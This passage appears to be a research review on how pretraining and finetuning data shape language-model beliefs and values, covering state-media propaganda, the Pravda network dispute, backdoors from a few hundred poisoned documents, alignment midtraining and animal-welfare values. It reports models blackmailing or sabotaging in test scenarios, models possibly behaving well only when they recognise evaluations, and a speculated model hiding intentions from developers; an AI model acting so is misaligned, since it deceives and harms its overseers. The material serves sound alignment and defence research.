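To test the effect of such text, Waight and colleagues continued pretraining Llama 2 13B separately on three sets of Chinese documents: news scripted by the state, other news from state-controlled outlets, and general web text. After training on 6,400 scripted documents, the model answered Chinese-language questions about Chinese politics more favourably to the government than the original model did in about 80% of comparisons. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, while a model trained on state-coordinated documents called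 China a democracy.

*How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* comes closer than any other research on coordinated text to varying something like consistency. It reports that all three sets of documents made the answers more favourable, but at the same number of documents, the scripted news had the strongest effect and general web text the weakest. Scripted articles presumably agree with one another more than articles that journalists write separately, but they may also praise the government more often and more openly, or discuss politics more. The researchers used existing articles and did not write a contradictory version of the scripted news, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of consistency.

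The size of the effect also depends on timing. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, published in Good Authority, cautions that recently added documents influence a model more. A few thousand documents at the end of training may therefore have a larger effect than the same documents scattered through pretraining. The article also reports no evidence that governments deliberately targeted language models in the past.

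Their evidence on commercial models is correlational. They studied 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within that country. For countries with less free media, models gave more pro-government answers in the local language relative to English. Messing repeated the analysis with current models in 38 countries and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and pro-government answers. State-controlled text could cause this pattern, but so could other differences between what people write in free and unfree countries. Censorship also removes critical text, which raises the favourable share just as adding favourable text does.

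One side's share of the data can rise because the other side withdraws. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched FineWeb, a large public collection of filtered web text, for articles from state media. They counted independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as state media. In English, outlets under state control supplied 39% of the state-media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Their share rose in 2016 because they had more pages in the collection, and rose much more steeply in 2024, mostly because independent broadcasters blocked web crawlers. State media of both kinds fell from 0.36% of all English pages in 2013 to 0.19% in 2025.

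The researchers applied the outlets' 2025 ratings to every year, which complicates the comparison. With the 2022 ratings, the increase was from 33% to 82%.

State media's share is far higher in some smaller languages, at 17.8% of Uyghur pages and 7.8% of Belarusian pages. More than half of these state-media pages come from controlled outlets. Gaber and colleagues' experiments with invented facts suggest that documents in other languages would do little to balance them. Political attitudes may transfer between languages more easily than facts, since Waight and colleagues found that training on Chinese state media also changed answers in other languages, especially those with similar writing systems.

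### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers to relevant questions. NewsGuard suggested that the network might be "grooming" language models by flooding the web with text that would end up in training data or search results.

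*LLMs grooming or data voids?* disputes this. Its researchers put 13 questions to four chatbots in April 2025, repeating them from two countries, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually with some caution about the claim. Almost all the citations were in answers to narrow questions about details that mainstream outlets had not covered. The researchers attribute them to data voids, which are subjects that reliable sources have published little about, so a search returns whatever exists. They also criticise NewsGuard for not releasing all its questions and for counting answers that identified a claim as disinformation.

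They expected successful grooming to produce Pravda citations across all kinds of questions, and took the absence of citations on broader questions as evidence against it. But poisoned training should also have its greatest effect on subjects that little other text covers. A false claim in a data void has the same advantage as a backdoor with an unused trigger phrase, because the planted text has no other text to compete with. The concentration of citations in narrow questions is therefore compatible with both explanations.

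Neither side measured the effect of training, because the chatbots could search the web and so could cite pages that were never in their training data. Researchers could test for an effect of training by turning search off, or by comparing models trained with and without the network's pages. The 33% and 5% figures also come from different questions and ways of counting, so they don't show a change over time.

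Newer evidence mostly concerns search. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, analysed 18,263 answers from four AI assistants during Latvia's parliamentary election. The assistants cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states in 34.6% of Russian-language answers, 9.8% of English ones and 4.0% of Latvian ones. These rates did not rise as the election approached, and the researchers attribute the differences mainly to how the assistants retrieve sources. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested models on subjects chosen because they had little or no mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each gave 128 answers, about 70% of which repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites. Because of how the subjects were chosen, that rate would be misleading as an estimate for ordinary questions.

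None of these studies varied how often a claim appeared or how consistent its versions were. They show that language models can repeat propaganda when they find little else, but not how many copies of a claim a model would need to learn it.

### Deduplication, source caps and filters

Deduplication, the removal of repeated text, works best against exact copies. FineWeb removes duplicates within each crawl of the web but not between crawls, so an article that stays online can enter the collection repeatedly. Li and colleagues found 118 million state-media articles in FineWeb. Removing duplicates across the whole collection would reduce that count to 58 million. State media's share of the collection might fall much less, because deduplication would also remove repeated copies of everything else.

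Coordinated text can vary in wording. In Graf and colleagues' test, removing duplicate documents did nothing to stop planted comments, because the pages they appeared on otherwise differed. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) describes campaigns in which AI rewrites a central message for many real users to post, so that it passes filters and resembles independent opinion. Rewording may also make the message more effective, since models learned to use implanted facts better from varied documents than from close paraphrases. Deduplication would therefore remove campaigns that post copies but leave the more varied ones, which are likely to teach a model more.

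A source cap limits how much text any one source can supply. It can help limit viewpoints whose influence depends on their share of the training data, but it is unlikely to stop a backdoor that needs only 250 documents unless the cap is extremely low. A cap on each website would also fail to contain a network of 150 sites, so developers would have to identify sites with a common owner. Discarding text would also do more harm in small languages, which have little to begin with. To cut state media from 17.8% to 5% of the Uyghur pages, a developer would have to discard about three quarters of the state-media pages, or 13.5% of all the Uyghur text.

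Quality filters mainly catch text that looks wrong. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports that FineWeb's filters keep only about 3% of the machine-generated junk pages that some websites serve to spoil training data. Even 3% could matter for a backdoor, because the number of such pages has no natural limit. Fluent claims are harder to catch. Zhang and colleagues expect most filters to miss the preferences they planted, which were in ordinary English. When Graf and colleagues had a model rewrite the training documents, as some developers do to improve quality, this removed the gibberish but preserved about two thirds of the planted claims. A filter that looks only for disagreement among documents would also miss a claim that many sources repeat.

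Filtering by origin avoids some of these problems. Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments separately from a page's main text, giving less weight to pages that accept anonymous posts, and comparing versions of a page from different crawls. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) filters out text from sites linked to Russian state media. It also filters Russian-language text by topic, on the ground that Russian law suppresses alternative views on certain subjects and so leaves the state-endorsed view overrepresented. This directly corrects that view's share of the data, but the developer must decide which majorities reflect real opinion and which reflect coercion.

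Developers can also check a model's answers after training. Alber and colleagues compared medical answers with a database of known relationships between drugs, diseases and other medical concepts, and caught 91.9% of the harmful content. This method works for facts that experts have already catalogued, but no similar database could settle whether an answer about a government is too favourable.

For contested claims, developers could add opposing text as well as remove planted text. Agreements with the independent broadcasters that now block crawlers would lower the controlled outlets' share of the training data without deleting anything, and more reporting on neglected subjects would fill data voids in search results and training data. Adding ordinary text doesn't protect against a backdoor in the same way, because that text doesn't contain the trigger. Training on clean text after the poisoning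 weakened the language-switching backdoor, but mixing the same amount of clean text in with the poison might not have.

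## Choosing training documents to give a model values

A developer has far more control over a model's training data than any propagandist does. To make a model honest, or willing to let people shut it down, the developer can add documents in which AI systems behave that way, remove documents in which they behave badly, or use documents that give reasons for the behaviour and connect it to many other subjects. Researchers call this alignment pretraining, or alignment midtraining when developers do it in the later stage of training. Here, an "aligned" model is one that has the values and behaviour its developers intended.

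### Adding and removing text about AI

Science fiction and safety research often describe machines that deceive their makers. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text makes models behave worse. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, they used a blocklist to remove text about AI and about sinister non-human minds, which was 9.3% of the pretraining data, and replaced it with repeats of other documents. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of their tokens. One model's synthetic documents showed AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations, and the other's showed them behaving badly.

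The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor could give the successor the developers' goals or secretly give it the AI's own. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

| Training data | Questions with matching synthetic documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
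| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

The two sets of synthetic documents had very unequal effects. On the matched questions, misaligned examples raised the log odds of a bad choice by 0.24, while aligned examples lowered them by 2.11, nearly nine times as much. This comparison uses log odds because percentages can distort it. The two sets were about the same size, so the share of documents on each side can't explain the difference.

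Ordinary web text may already contain so many depictions of sinister machines that adding another 1% has little effect. The aligned examples also agree with much of the other training text, since most writers disapprove of deceit by people or machines. Tice and colleagues point out that their aligned documents often show an AI considering the bad option and rejecting it, so a model learns about the temptation along with the right response. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and the researchers had the budget for only one training run per condition.

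Adding aligned examples worked better than removing text about AI, and doing both worked about as well as adding examples alone. This comparison doesn't hold the amount of data fixed, because the filter changed over 9% of the pretraining text and the additions changed only 1%. The filter also removed neutral and favourable discussion of AI, so the filtered model was trained on almost no text about AI systems in difficult situations.

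The 9% figure also overstates how far the values spread. For each of 2,671 test questions, the researchers generated about 2,800 documents of each kind about similar scenarios. They wrote no documents for the other 1,503 questions, which came from a textbook on AI safety. The drop from 40% to 6% on those questions is better evidence of a general disposition. But the same model wrote both sets of questions, in the same two-option format and about the same kinds of risk.

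### After post-training

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, which included about 150,000 examples on safety. When a system prompt asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on aligned examples made the bad choice on 9% of the matched questions, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on misaligned examples scored between the two. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training.

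Adding aligned documents late in training gave most of the benefit with far fewer documents. In one version, they made up half of a final billion tokens after midtraining. After post-training, this model made the bad choice 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on about ten times as much synthetic text spread through its training. As with implanted facts, a document's influence seems to depend on when it appears in training as well as on how many others agree with it.

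### The same documents in a larger model

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test of these documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The researchers trained one version on 230,000 aligned documents, one on 230,000 misaligned documents, and one on neither. The two sets of documents were the same size, about 340 million tokens each. All three versions then went through supervised finetuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning, without any safety training.

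The effect shrank as the tests became less like the documents. On the two-option questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller and every model behaved better than Tice and colleagues' models had. In most chat tests, aligned and misaligned documents led to similar scores, with two exceptions. Aligned documents gave better results in a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail someone, while misaligned documents gave better results on a benchmark of concern for human well-being. In agentic tests, where a model carries out tasks instead of answering questions, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

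In the chat tests, models trained on either the aligned or the misaligned documents did as well as or better than the model trained without them. OpenAI suggests that either set might make the subject of AI alignment more prominent to the model. If so, the topic of the documents mattered more than their viewpoint.

OpenAI also notes that 340 million tokens may have been too few. But the late additions that worked for Tice and colleagues totaled only about 500 million, so the amount of data is probably not the whole explanation. The larger model, the reasoning training and the more realistic tests could each have contributed.

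### Early and late reflections

Values may need to enter training early to affect how a model behaves in unfamiliar situations. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short reflections into about 10% of their pretraining documents. A language model wrote each reflection in the first person, commenting on the preceding text in light of a constitution (a written statement of the desired values). The reflections averaged 53 tokens and added 0.55% to the training text.

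The researchers trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, either spreading the reflections throughout pretraining or adding them only in its final stage. The loss covered exactly the same tokens in both cases, so this is a cleaner test of timing than Tice and colleagues' comparison. On moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted, early reflections reduced risky choices by 19 percentage points more than late ones did. Neither late reflections nor removing harmful documents improved results on these dilemmas. But late reflections protected against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to comply with harmful requests, at least as well as early ones did.

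The gap on the dilemmas was only about 4 points in a smaller model with 1.7 billion parameters and less training. Most of the gap disappeared when the assistant's example answers in post-training did not match the voice and values of the reflections. Minder and colleagues describe this as a failure to attach the assistant to the persona the model learned in pretraining.

Their smaller experiments offer some evidence about connectedness. Models improved less at following the constitution when reflections appeared only in harmful documents, or only in harmless ones, than when they appeared in both, though the restriction may also have reduced the number of reflections. Third-person reflections worked hardly better than none, so it seems that a value must be expressed as the speaker's own, as well as across a wide range of subjects.

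### Showing the reason for an action

The documents in OpenAI's test mostly depicted AI systems making choices, while Anthropic put more emphasis on why an assistant should make them. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) worked with Claude Sonnet 4, which blackmailed people, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime in 22% of fictional test scenarios. They trained it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted a similar temptation, but the rate fell only to 15%.

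The researchers then generated new responses to such scenarios with a system prompt that encouraged careful ethical thinking, and removed the prompt before training. In these responses, the assistant still resisted every temptation but was more likely to discuss its values and obligations. Training on the best of these sets lowered the rate to about 3%. The researchers repeated some of the comparisons with every set cut to exactly 8,000 transcripts and got similar results, so the number of examples can't explain the difference, though the new responses may have been longer.

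The persona account offers one explanation. An assistant that leaves a rival system alone might be honest or just busy with another task. One that explains why sabotage would be wrong is much more likely to behave well elsewhere, so each such example is stronger evidence about the assistant's character.

A third set was even less like the test. In it, users faced ethical dilemmas and the assistant gave thoughtful advice, so the assistant itself had nothing to gain from misbehaving. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of transcripts in which the assistant resisted temptation. The advice also produced the best overall score on a broader automated check for misbehaviour. Training on close copies of the test improved the test result but barely improved the score on the broader check.

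Kutasov and colleagues also tried teaching Claude's constitution through synthetic documents. To compare the formats fairly, they turned each document into a conversation with much the same content. The documents taught the model the constitution's contents better than the conversations did, but their advantage was smaller on open-ended questions, which depend more on behaviour. A large set of documents combined with stories about admirable AI systems reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. The researchers did not compare this set with an equal amount of other text, and they don't know whether the stories need any theme beyond a kind and ethical AI.

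In a smaller Claude model, the benefit of the constitutional documents lasted through reinforcement learning and grew. That training rewarded harmless behaviour, whereas OpenAI's training rewarded success on technical problems. The documents also differed, so the two results don't show whether explanations make an effect last.

### One set of examples, two explanations

In 2026, Chloe Li and colleagues proposed model spec midtraining, a method that uses documents to control what a model learns from later examples. The model first trains on documents about its specification, the developer's description of how it should behave and why, and then on examples of the behaviour. In one experiment, the examples expressed a liking for cream cheese. Some models had first trained on documents that linked this taste to affordability, and others on documents that linked it to America. If the method works,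 the same examples should make the first group favour affordable things and the second favour American things.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated this with six models. Documents praising America might make a model more patriotic without any help from the cheese, so they calculated an interaction:

(documents and examples) − (examples only) − (documents only) + (neither),

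where each term is the strength of the trait after that training. A positive result means that the documents and examples do more together than their separate effects would predict. Seven of the twelve results were positive and statistically distinguishable from zero, one of them marginally. The effects were inconsistent. Mistral's Nemo model had the largest effect for affordability, at 0.199, but almost none for America.

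The method did better against blackmail and similar misbehaviour. In the original experiments with Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of such misbehaviour was 68% before the training, 48% after training on examples alone and 5% when documents came first. Baines and colleagues tested the released models and got almost the same figures. The models trained with and without the documents saw the same examples but different total amounts of text.

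A stricter experiment used an invented world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described clerks who follow a charter, which ranks qualified crews by rules such as which has had the fewest voyages that year. Another set described clerks who choose the cheapest crew. A control model trained on an equal amount of unrelated text. All the models then trained on 8,192 examples in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest crew.

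The researchers tested the models on cases where the two rules disagreed. After 190 million tokens of midtraining, a 110-billion-parameter model followed the charter 90% of the time when the documents were about the charter, and chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time when they were about profit. The examples and the amount of text were the same in both cases, so the viewpoint in the documents must have determined how the model generalised from the examples.

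### A few contradictory examples

The effect was easy to undo. Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with cases in which the assistant broke the charter by choosing a cheaper crew. The model that had read about the charter then followed it 13% of the time. When they made the opposite change to the training data of the model that had read about profit, its choice of the cheapest crew fell from 92% to 46%.

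The 164 examples that distinguished between the motives, two per cent of the total, all favoured the one that the documents had opposed. The other 8,028 fitted both motives equally well, so they were not evidence for either. By the odds formula for personas, only the 164 would affect which motive the model learned, so their share of the total understates their influence.

In conversation, the model also gave little sign of the change. It still knew the charter's rules and endorsed them about as often as before. In another experiment, a Gemma model learned the task through reinforcement learning instead of from example answers. The charter documents increased how often it followed the charter by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 after supervised finetuning. When the researchers let the model reason first, it often discussed ideas from the charter, sometimes quoting the charter word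 for word, but then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

Specification documents can still offer some protection against contradictory examples. Baines and colleagues added such examples to the training against blackmail. When they made up 2% of that training, Qwen2.5's rate of misbehaviour was 31% with the documents and 65% without them. At 20%, the rate returned to its original 67% even with the documents. A newer Qwen model did not return to its original rate until the share reached 80%.

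*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a way to prepare a model for bad examples. Midtraining introduces a special token, which later finetuning uses to mark risky advice written in a distinctive style, such as German or Shakespearean English. The style spread to other answers, but the harmful behaviour spread much less. Inoculation prompting, which explains the bad behaviour in the training prompt, worked better, so the midtraining method is at best a supplement to it.

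### Descriptions without demonstrations

Baines and colleagues tested whether a developer can describe good principles and leave the model to work out the behaviour, as Kutasov and colleagues' results might suggest. They left two of the charter's seven clauses out of the finetuning examples. After reading about those two clauses, their largest model followed them 53% of the time, compared with 19% for the control. A 27-billion-parameter model improved only from 26% to 37%.

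The charter documents included worked cases, which are close to demonstrations. When the researchers replaced the worked cases for those two clauses with general descriptions of the same length, the improvement shrank in both models. This agrees with Anthropic's results better than it first appears to, because Kutasov and colleagues' most successful training combined examples of good behaviour with reasons for it.

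Finetuning on some rules can also weaken others. Baines and colleagues used documents to teach a model eight conventions of an invented programming language, then finetuned it on 1,024 examples, most of which demonstrated only four of them. Its use of the other four fell from 74.6% to 49.6%. The experiment tested coding habits rather than values, but a developer who demonstrates only part of a constitution could weaken the rest in the same way.

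Google DeepMind found a similar gap between knowledge and behaviour when it tried to give Gemini 3 Flash a set of positive traits. Its researchers wrote documents about a Gemini with those traits, and conversations in which the assistant displayed them. Early versions trained on the documents could list the traits but did not reliably show them in conversation. In the final tests, which included agentic tasks and long conversations under pressure, training on the conversations improved every measure of alignment. Training on the documents improved most measures and often added to the effect of the conversations. The researchers got no benefit from midtraining for many weeks, and they did not test their changes separately to find out which ones made it work.

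Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement rather than a new experiment, but it comes from the company that reported some of the most encouraging results.

### Would a model notice that the documents are invented?

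One critic of alignment pretraining worries that it could work for moderately capable models but backfire in stronger ones. Real events leave traces in replies, reviews and later references, while synthetic documents are mentioned only in other synthetic documents, if at all. Language models are good at inferring who wrote a text, so a capable one might recognise the documents as fabricated. The experiments with reliable and unreliable tags suggest that the model could then learn from them differently.

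The critic worries more about what the model would infer about its developers. It would have been trained on many stories like *The Matrix*, in which the hero rebels after discovering that his captors invented his world. A model that saw itself in this role might distrust its developers and hide its intentions. If values from pretraining survive later training, this distrust might survive too. The critic calls this argument speculative.

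A researcher who had worked on alignment pretraining replied that no experiment supports this prediction. The researcher thought a model without good initial expectations is more likely to resent its later training than a well-disposed model is to resent its earlier training. The researcher also cited *Believe It or Not*, which found that the apparent credibility of sources had little effect on implanted facts. The critic answered that the same study found that false claims about basic science were brittle and could be detected inside the model. The study also used only 20 million tokens per claim, far fewer than alignment pretraining does.

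Another commenter doubted that a model would be aware enough of its own situation to object during pretraining. To object later, it would have to remember the documents in detail. By then it would have trained on synthetic text for many other purposes and would have little reason to single these documents out. The critic thinks the model might single them out because invented news reports, unlike practice problems, misrepresent the world.

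Both sides liked telling the model that the documents are synthetic and explaining their purpose, though neither cited a test of whether this weakens their effect. Some successful methods already avoid most of the deception. Kutasov and colleagues used clearly fictional stories, and the reflections in Minder and colleagues' experiments commented on real documents.

OpenAI warns that documents about AI systems facing ethical tests may make a model better at recognising such tests. The model might then behave well when researchers are measuring it without behaving any better elsewhere.

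### What a curator can justify now

For a curator with a limited budget, the strongest case is for improving the assistant's example conversations before adding documents. The quality of the answers matters more than their number. In Anthropic's advice dataset, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely. Skipping that step raised misbehaviour from about 1% to 19%.

The curator should then look for the few examples that distinguish the intended motive from a plausible rival, because they may determine what the model learns from the rest of the data. Reviewing examples one at a time isn't enough. When Google DeepMind tried to teach Gemini to ask for clarification of unclear requests, each example looked sensible, but training on all of them made Gemini ask for clarification even when the question was "What is 1+1?". Before training, Google DeepMind's researchers now use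 a language model to find and count recurring patterns in batches of examples.

Deleting bad examples does not reliably stop a model from learning a bad habit. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied habits that Gemini models picked up from finetuning on answers written by another model, including confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived scenario. For some small groups of prompts, dropping the prompts did not remove the habit, but having a different model write the answers did. When a developer suspects a problem, replacing the answers is therefore worth trying before discarding the prompts. Filtering still makes sense for information that would be dangerous in itself, such as details of how developers monitor a model's reasoning.

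Adding aligned documents late in training is a reasonable supplement because it needs no new pretraining run, and in Tice and colleagues' experiments average scores on general benchmarks fell by only about 2 percentage points. The documents should express the same values as the conversations and give reasons along with worked cases from many subjects. Adding them from the start of pretraining costs much more, and the evidence for doing so comes mainly from models with at most 3 billion parameters.

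Later training can still undo a model's alignment. When Minder and colleagues continued training their models on chemistry, alignment declined in all of them, but mixing in earlier safety data equal to 5% of the chemistry examples restored most of what was lost. A developer should therefore keep some of that data in every later stage and repeat the tests after each one. The tests should use agentic tasks that look nothing like the documents and include a control model trained on the same amount of unrelated text.

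## Which minority values models absorb

Few groups with unusual values can add documents to a developer's training data. Vegans, speakers of small languages and members of minority faiths mostly depend on existing text by and about them. A model trained on that text may be unable to express a group's values, may express them only when a prompt calls for them, or may hold them by default, acting on them even when nobody has mentioned the group or its concerns.

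### Available values and default values

Suppose that 2% of the texts on a question come from one group, and that a certain cue, such as a religious greeting, is 50 times likelier in that group's texts than in other people's. By Bayes' rule, a model that matches these frequencies gives the group a probability of

(0.02 × 50) ÷ (0.02 × 50 + 0.98 × 1) = 1.00 ÷ (1.00 + 0.98) ≈ 51%

when the prompt contains the cue. When the prompt gives no hint of who wrote it, the probability stays at 2%. A second, independent cue of the same strength would raise it to 98%. The group's values are available to this model, but they are not its default, and if it always gave its most likely answer it might never express them unprompted.

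Two per cent of the texts on a question could be ten documents or a million. If only ten express a group's views, the model may have learned too little about those views to express them, even when given a strong cue.

Post-training makes it harder to predict from the training data which values a model will express. A base model continues a text as its likely writer would, so cues about the writer change whose views it reproduces. An assistant replies to the writer, and it may recognise that a user is devout but still give the answer it gives everyone else. On the persona account, the model's default values are those it learned to associate with the assistant persona, which may differ from those of the user or of most writers.

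Many current models seem able to take animal welfare into account but don't seem to do so reliably by default. In the travel-booking test, for example, models were much more likely to avoid excursions that exploit animals when the system prompt mentioned animal welfare.

### What opinion surveys measure

Researchers often compare models with opinion polls. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues released OpinionQA, an influential dataset for this purpose. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) describes it as having 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 surveys of Americans between 2017 and 2021, with separate answers for 60 demographic groups. Researchers can compare each group's answers with the probabilities a model gives to the same options.

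The choice of measure affects how distinct a group looks. If one group splits 52 to 48 on a question and another splits 48 to 52, their majority answers are opposite even though their opinions are almost the same. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* warns that a test based only on majority answers can exaggerate differences in this way.

A model's answer may also depend on the wording of the question. *Beyond Prompt Brittleness* (Ceron, Falk and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 239 policy statements from voting guides in seven European countries, and on paraphrased, negated and reversed versions of them. It analysed a model's stance on a statement only if the stance stayed the same across these versions. The larger models were more reliable and agreed more with left-leaning parties overall. Their answers favoured environmental protection and a larger welfare state, but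 also law and order, and showed no consistent preference on migration or foreign policy.

These models, such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, are now old. Their mix of positions is weak evidence against the idea that models absorb a coherent political programme as a whole.

More recent research shows that models absorb a good deal about what different groups think. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) had Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 estimate how groups of Europeans had answered recent surveys. In 382 cases where a group differed from the national figure by more than sampling noise, the Claude models got the direction right 79% to 83% of the time, compared with 77% for a statistical model based on demographics. In 14% to 20% of these cases, the Claude models' estimate for the group exactly matched the national figure, which the paper counted as half right.

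This is evidence that the models can at least predict many groups' opinions. It doesn't show that they could argue for those opinions as well as a member of the group would, and it isn't evidence of which opinions the models hold by default.

Large groups can be hard to represent too. *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* (2026) trained models to reproduce the opinions of Swiss candidates, German parties and American voters. The results were consistently worse for people and parties in the centre and on the right.

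### Political leanings in the data

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of models' political leanings in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* They sampled documents from the training data of three open model families and used language models to classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. They also measured each dataset's stance on eight policy issues as

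(supporting documents − opposing documents) ÷ (supporting documents + opposing documents),

and compared it with the stance of the model trained on that data. The last column of the table gives the correlation between the two across the eight issues.

| Training data | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one | Correlation with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 | 0.92 |
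| Olmo 3, midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| Olmo 3, supervised finetuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 | 0.96 |
| Olmo 3, preference tuning | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 | 0.93 |
| Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 | 0.88 |
| Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 | 0.66 (not significant) |

A view's share of the data can change sharply between training stages. Among documents with a political leaning, 36% were right-leaning in Olmo 3's pretraining data, compared with 14% in its supervised finetuning data.

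The match between data and models is close but only correlational, as Ceron and colleagues acknowledge. Each correlation is based on eight issues. The pretraining datasets also resemble one another, with an average correlation of 0.96, so a model's stances would probably match a dataset it wasn't trained on almost as well as its own. And a high correlation shows only that a model and its data lean the same way on the same issues. The model could still be far more or less extreme than the data.

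### When stances form

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) studied what post-training contributes by training the same base models on different data. They used Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They asked the models 550 questions about values at many points during training, and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer took a supportive, opposing or neutral stance on the issue.

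Supervised finetuning changed the models' stances early. Training a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, hardly changed neutrality but raised support for immigration by 0.15.

The difference reflected the data. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, while 67% of those in Alpaca supported the position. Developers use both datasets mainly to teach models to follow instructions, so they may change a model's values without intending to.

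Preference tuning on two popular datasets had less effect. Bhatia and colleagues describe the changes as minimal, although one method raised support on climate change by 0.27. The preferred and rejected answers in these datasets differ mostly in style and seldom in stance, so training on them does little to change the model's views. When the researchers trained on pairs of answers they had written to take opposite sides, the effect depended on the method. One common method raised support for immigration by 0.53 when the preferred answers supported it, while another left the model's stance almost unchanged.

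Ceron and colleagues seem to reach a different conclusion, because Olmo 3's base model already had the same leanings as the finished assistant. But Olmo 3's finetuning data leaned the same way as its pretraining data, so there was no reason to expect finetuning to reverse those leanings. Bhatia and colleagues did not study pretraining. Their comparison shows that the choice of finetuning data can change a model's stance, though the two datasets differ in much more than the opinions they contain.

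### Animal welfare as a test case

Concern for animals is a convenient value to study because it is mostly absent from developers' alignment data. Researchers at Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a small research organisation, have tested whether training on documents can make it a model's default. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on 2,500 to 5,400 synthetic documents, depending on the experiment. The documents included policy memos, research abstracts and news reports. They described competent institutions that took animal welfare into account and got better results, but contained no instructions to care about animals.

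The researchers then asked 26 questions, many of which did not mention animal welfare. In one, a farmer wanted help planning to spray a cornfield. A language model scored the answers on criteria such as whether they mentioned harm to animals and suggested ways to reduce it. This comes closer to testing default values than an opinion survey does.

As a control, they used the same procedure to train another model on documents about urban density, a subject they considered politically similar. This model scored 44.8%, while the model trained on the animal documents scored 55.7%. The animal-trained model's responses also showed more compassion for humans, although its documents were only about animals.

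A second comparison trained a model on questions with compassionate answers instead of documents. Immediately after training, the document model scored 76.8% and the question-and-answer model 40.4%. After 2,500 examples of ordinary instruction-following, the scores were 47.9% and 41.7%. After 5,000, they were 52.2% and 51.7%, no longer a significant difference. The documents' advantage over questions and answers did not survive this finetuning, although the paper's list of contributions describes the documents' effect as surviving later finetuning.

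Both models had trained on compassionate text and both ended at about 52%, so the loss of the advantage doesn't mean the value was lost. The researchers would have needed a third model, with the same instruction training but no compassionate text, to show how much of the value remained.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh also compared two sets of 5,400 documents. One set contained the claim that AI systems trained to be helpful, harmless and honest naturally develop empathy for animals, and the other did not mention AI. The first set made the model more compassionate. This fits the persona account, since a value is more likely to become a default if the model associates it with the assistant.

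Later training also affects whether a model keeps a value it learned from documents. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) took a Llama model trained on 3,000 compassion documents and finetuned it on 5,000 examples of either general helpfulness or coding. Before this finetuning, the model scored 60.2% for compassion on 30 English questions. Helpfulness training lowered the score to 35.7%. After coding training, the score was 65.2%, not significantly different from the score before finetuning.

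The helpfulness data may have made the model worse in general. Its score on control questions, which check that a model doesn't extend moral concern to things that clearly can't feel, fell from 56% to 22%. The experiment also didn't include a third subject for comparison, so it can't show whether coding protects values or this kind of helpfulness data damages them.

Results on a broader test of moral reasoning are hard to interpret. The coding model led the helpfulness model by 25.5 points in a run with 67 English questions, but by only 2.8 points on the 67 English questions in a multilingual run.

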